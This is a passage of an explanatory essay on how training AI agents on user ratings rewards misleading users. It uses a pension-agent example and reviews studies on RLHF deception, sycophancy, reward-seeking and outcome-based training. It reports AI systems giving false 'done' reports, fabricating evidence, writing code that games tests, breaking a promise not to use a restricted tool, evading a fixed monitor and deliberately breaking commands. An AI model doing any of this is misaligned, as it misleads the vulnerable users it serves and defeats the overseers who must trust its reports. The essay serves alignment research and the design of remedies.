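People approved more of the work, but hardly any more of it was correct. The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed every test that the students checking them thought of. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort.

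Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right. The model that answered the questions received stories cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. After they fixed these faults in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming task, where they also found shortened inputs.

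The critique greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, where a sensible developer gives both the model and its judge the information they need. It matters less for the widow's case, because a reward model that scores an argument without seeing the story is in much the same position as a caller who rates an agent without seeing the form. The critics also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that training on *user* feedback has already had this effect in real products.

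### What happened in real products

The best-known case is the ChatGPT update of April 2025. The model, which was trained partly on user ratings, became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI believes the problem came from several changes that together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

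The update had passed its tests. A small trial suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI gave this more weight than the opinion of expert testers who thought the model felt "slightly off". A company that trains an agent on ratings and then tests it with ratings may well miss the same fault twice, because a rating like the widow's 5 would count in the agent's favour in both training and testing.

This case confirms that user ratings can contribute to a harmful change in a real product, though the change was towards flattery rather than false reports of finished work. Experienced users of coding agents complain about such reports, but their complaints do not show that training on ratings caused the problem.

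Cursor has argued that it is harder for a model to cheat successfully when it is trained on real users. In a simulation, cheating produces a higher score, but Cursor writes that "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". This is a good argument when the users are programmers, who find out when their code doesn't run, but it fails when users never find out that the agent cheated.

### Learning to please the grader

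Models learn from automated graders as well as from people. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model comes to prioritise the grader's judgment over what its users or developers want. This is hard to see from behaviour alone, because a model whose goal is honesty and one whose goal is a good score act identically as long as the grader rewards honesty.

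The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without it.

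| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On questions of coding style, where neither choice is dishonest, the later versions also sided with the grader more often, though the size of the increase varied by task. These were intermediate versions from a single run, and OpenAI did not release them. The results show that this kind of training can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks earns a reward, but they do not show how strongly this affects current products.

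The late version's 9% is lower than any figure from the early version, so a company that tested the late version while the model believed honesty was being graded would have been pleased with the result. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may behave badly when the grader is flawed or absent. If a company's own staff test a pension agent and check every form, the agent may be honest with them and still tell the widow "done" when the work isn't finished.

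### Training on verified outcomes

The most direct remedy is to reward the agent for what happened instead of what the user believes happened. For the failed submission, the pension office's receipt number would be enough proof. If saying "done" without one counted as a failure, the agent would gain nothing by saying it. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on whether its work was correct got more right and, when it was wrong, misled people far less often.

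The reward for an agent that fills in pension applications should depend on whether the form is correct, even if the correct form leads to a refusal. If a company rewards every approved pension, the agent may learn to understate applicants' incomes, because those applications succeed. A widow could then receive a pension and perhaps be told two years later to repay it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, show how a good outcome can hide bad methods. They trained small models to answer questions by searching, and left a forbidden source of correct answers within reach. After training that rewarded only correct answers, one model's use of that source rose from 0.1% of cases to practically all of them. The paper reports that such training drove deception to nearly 100% in all its tasks, but its results show this clearly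 only for the search task. In a role-playing task, the rates after training ranged from 31% to 93%.

Their remedy is a second model that reads the agent's full record and accuses it of specific deceptions, citing evidence. A third model checks each accusation, and the agent loses reward if the accusation holds up. The accuser keeps learning as the agent changes. In the search task, this reduced use of the forbidden source to zero, and the model answered 47% of questions correctly without it, up from 33% before training. With a fixed monitor instead, the same model still used the forbidden source 37% of the time because it had found ways around the monitor. For a pension agent, this method could catch a "done" that contradicts the agent's own record, but like any check on that record, it would miss an amount that the agent misheard.

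Li and colleagues also prove that the average penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving, which means that checks can be rare if the penalty is large. In the pension example, suppose that the company checks a share *a* of the calls from users who cannot check for themselves. If it finds a false "done", it replaces the user's 5 with a penalty of −*P*. Honesty earns more when

5(1 − *a*) − *aP* < 2, or *P* > (3 − 5*a*) / *a*

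The penalty has to exceed 10 points if the company checks one call in five, and 55 points if it checks one in twenty. Penalties this large would be ruinous as fines, but they are practical in training because they are only numbers. However, the agent must not be able to tell which calls the company will check, or it will be honest only in those.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some outcomes take months to appear, so the company would have to wait for them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference hindsight makes to feedback. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant, one on ratings given straight after the conversation and the other on ratings given after the customer had learned whether the product met her needs. Language models played the customers during training. Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the two versions.

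| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two assistants apart until they learned what they had bought. In one example from the study, the assistant trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution she needed, but neither did.

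OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its own failure, writing in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change helps if users eventually discover the truth, as the shoppers did, but the widow may never learn why no money has come.

The feedback should therefore come from the office, which could tell the company whether each form arrived, whether the entries were correct and why it rejected any of them. Random call-backs to users could supply facts the office lacks, such as what the widow's son really sends. She would have to agree to share this with the company, and the office would need a reason to do the extra work.

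The delay is awkward for a company that updates its agent often. If an office takes 60 days to decide and the company releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor does, the version that handled the call will be 288 releases old by the time of the decision. The company can still train the current version on the old call and its outcome. But in the meantime it will have immediate ratings from every caller and verified outcomes from almost none, so it will be tempted to train on the ratings.

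### Leaving out ratings from people who could not know

A company could also ignore ratings from users who had no way to check the work. In the pension example, honest reports then beat "done" by 2 to 1 among the remaining ratings. This approach is cheap and needs no help from the office.

However, leaving out the widow's ratings removes the reward for deceiving her without adding a penalty. If the agent can tell callers apart, nothing in its training then depends on how it treats her. Cursor had a similar problem when its agent, Composer, sometimes produced broken tool commands and Cursor left these failures out of the training data. AI Beat (2026) reports that Composer learned to break its commands on purpose when a task was hard, because it was not penalized for those failures. A pension agent could similarly learn to make an effort only for callers whose ratings count.

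Leaving out her ratings also discards what she can judge, including whether the agent spoke too fast, understood her dialect, let her finish and treated her with respect. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of callers cannot check the agent's work and the company tries out faster speech. The other 70% like it and raise their ratings by 0.2 points, while the 30% struggle to follow and would lower theirs by 1 point. Across all callers, the average would fall by 0.16 points, but the company counts only the 70%, so it sees an improvement and keeps the faster speech. After many such changes, the agent would suit people who can read but be harder to use for those who need it most.

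These users are probably already missing from the data. ZenML's account of the discussion at Cursor mentions that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over-represent people who bother to click. A caller with a basic phone may have no way to give such a rating.

It is also hard to decide whose ratings to leave out. A company that excluded only people who cannot read would keep many ratings that are just as uninformed, because a graduate who doesn't know the benefit rules can't judge her income category either. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what the evaluator could see and what she believed, and interpreting her feedback accordingly. In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while this method found it in three, one of them by luck. But the method requires knowing how much each user trusts the agent, and even perfect knowledge of a user's beliefs may not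 reveal what she would have wanted if she had seen everything.

A simpler approach is to exclude questions instead of people. The company could ask the widow whether the agent let her finish and whether she could follow it, and use her answers in full. It would find out from the office whether the form went in and was right. To keep callers like her represented, it could make sure that their verified outcomes make up at least their share of the training data. This would cost more than collecting ratings, because the people whose outcomes are hardest to look up on a screen are also the hardest to reach by phone.
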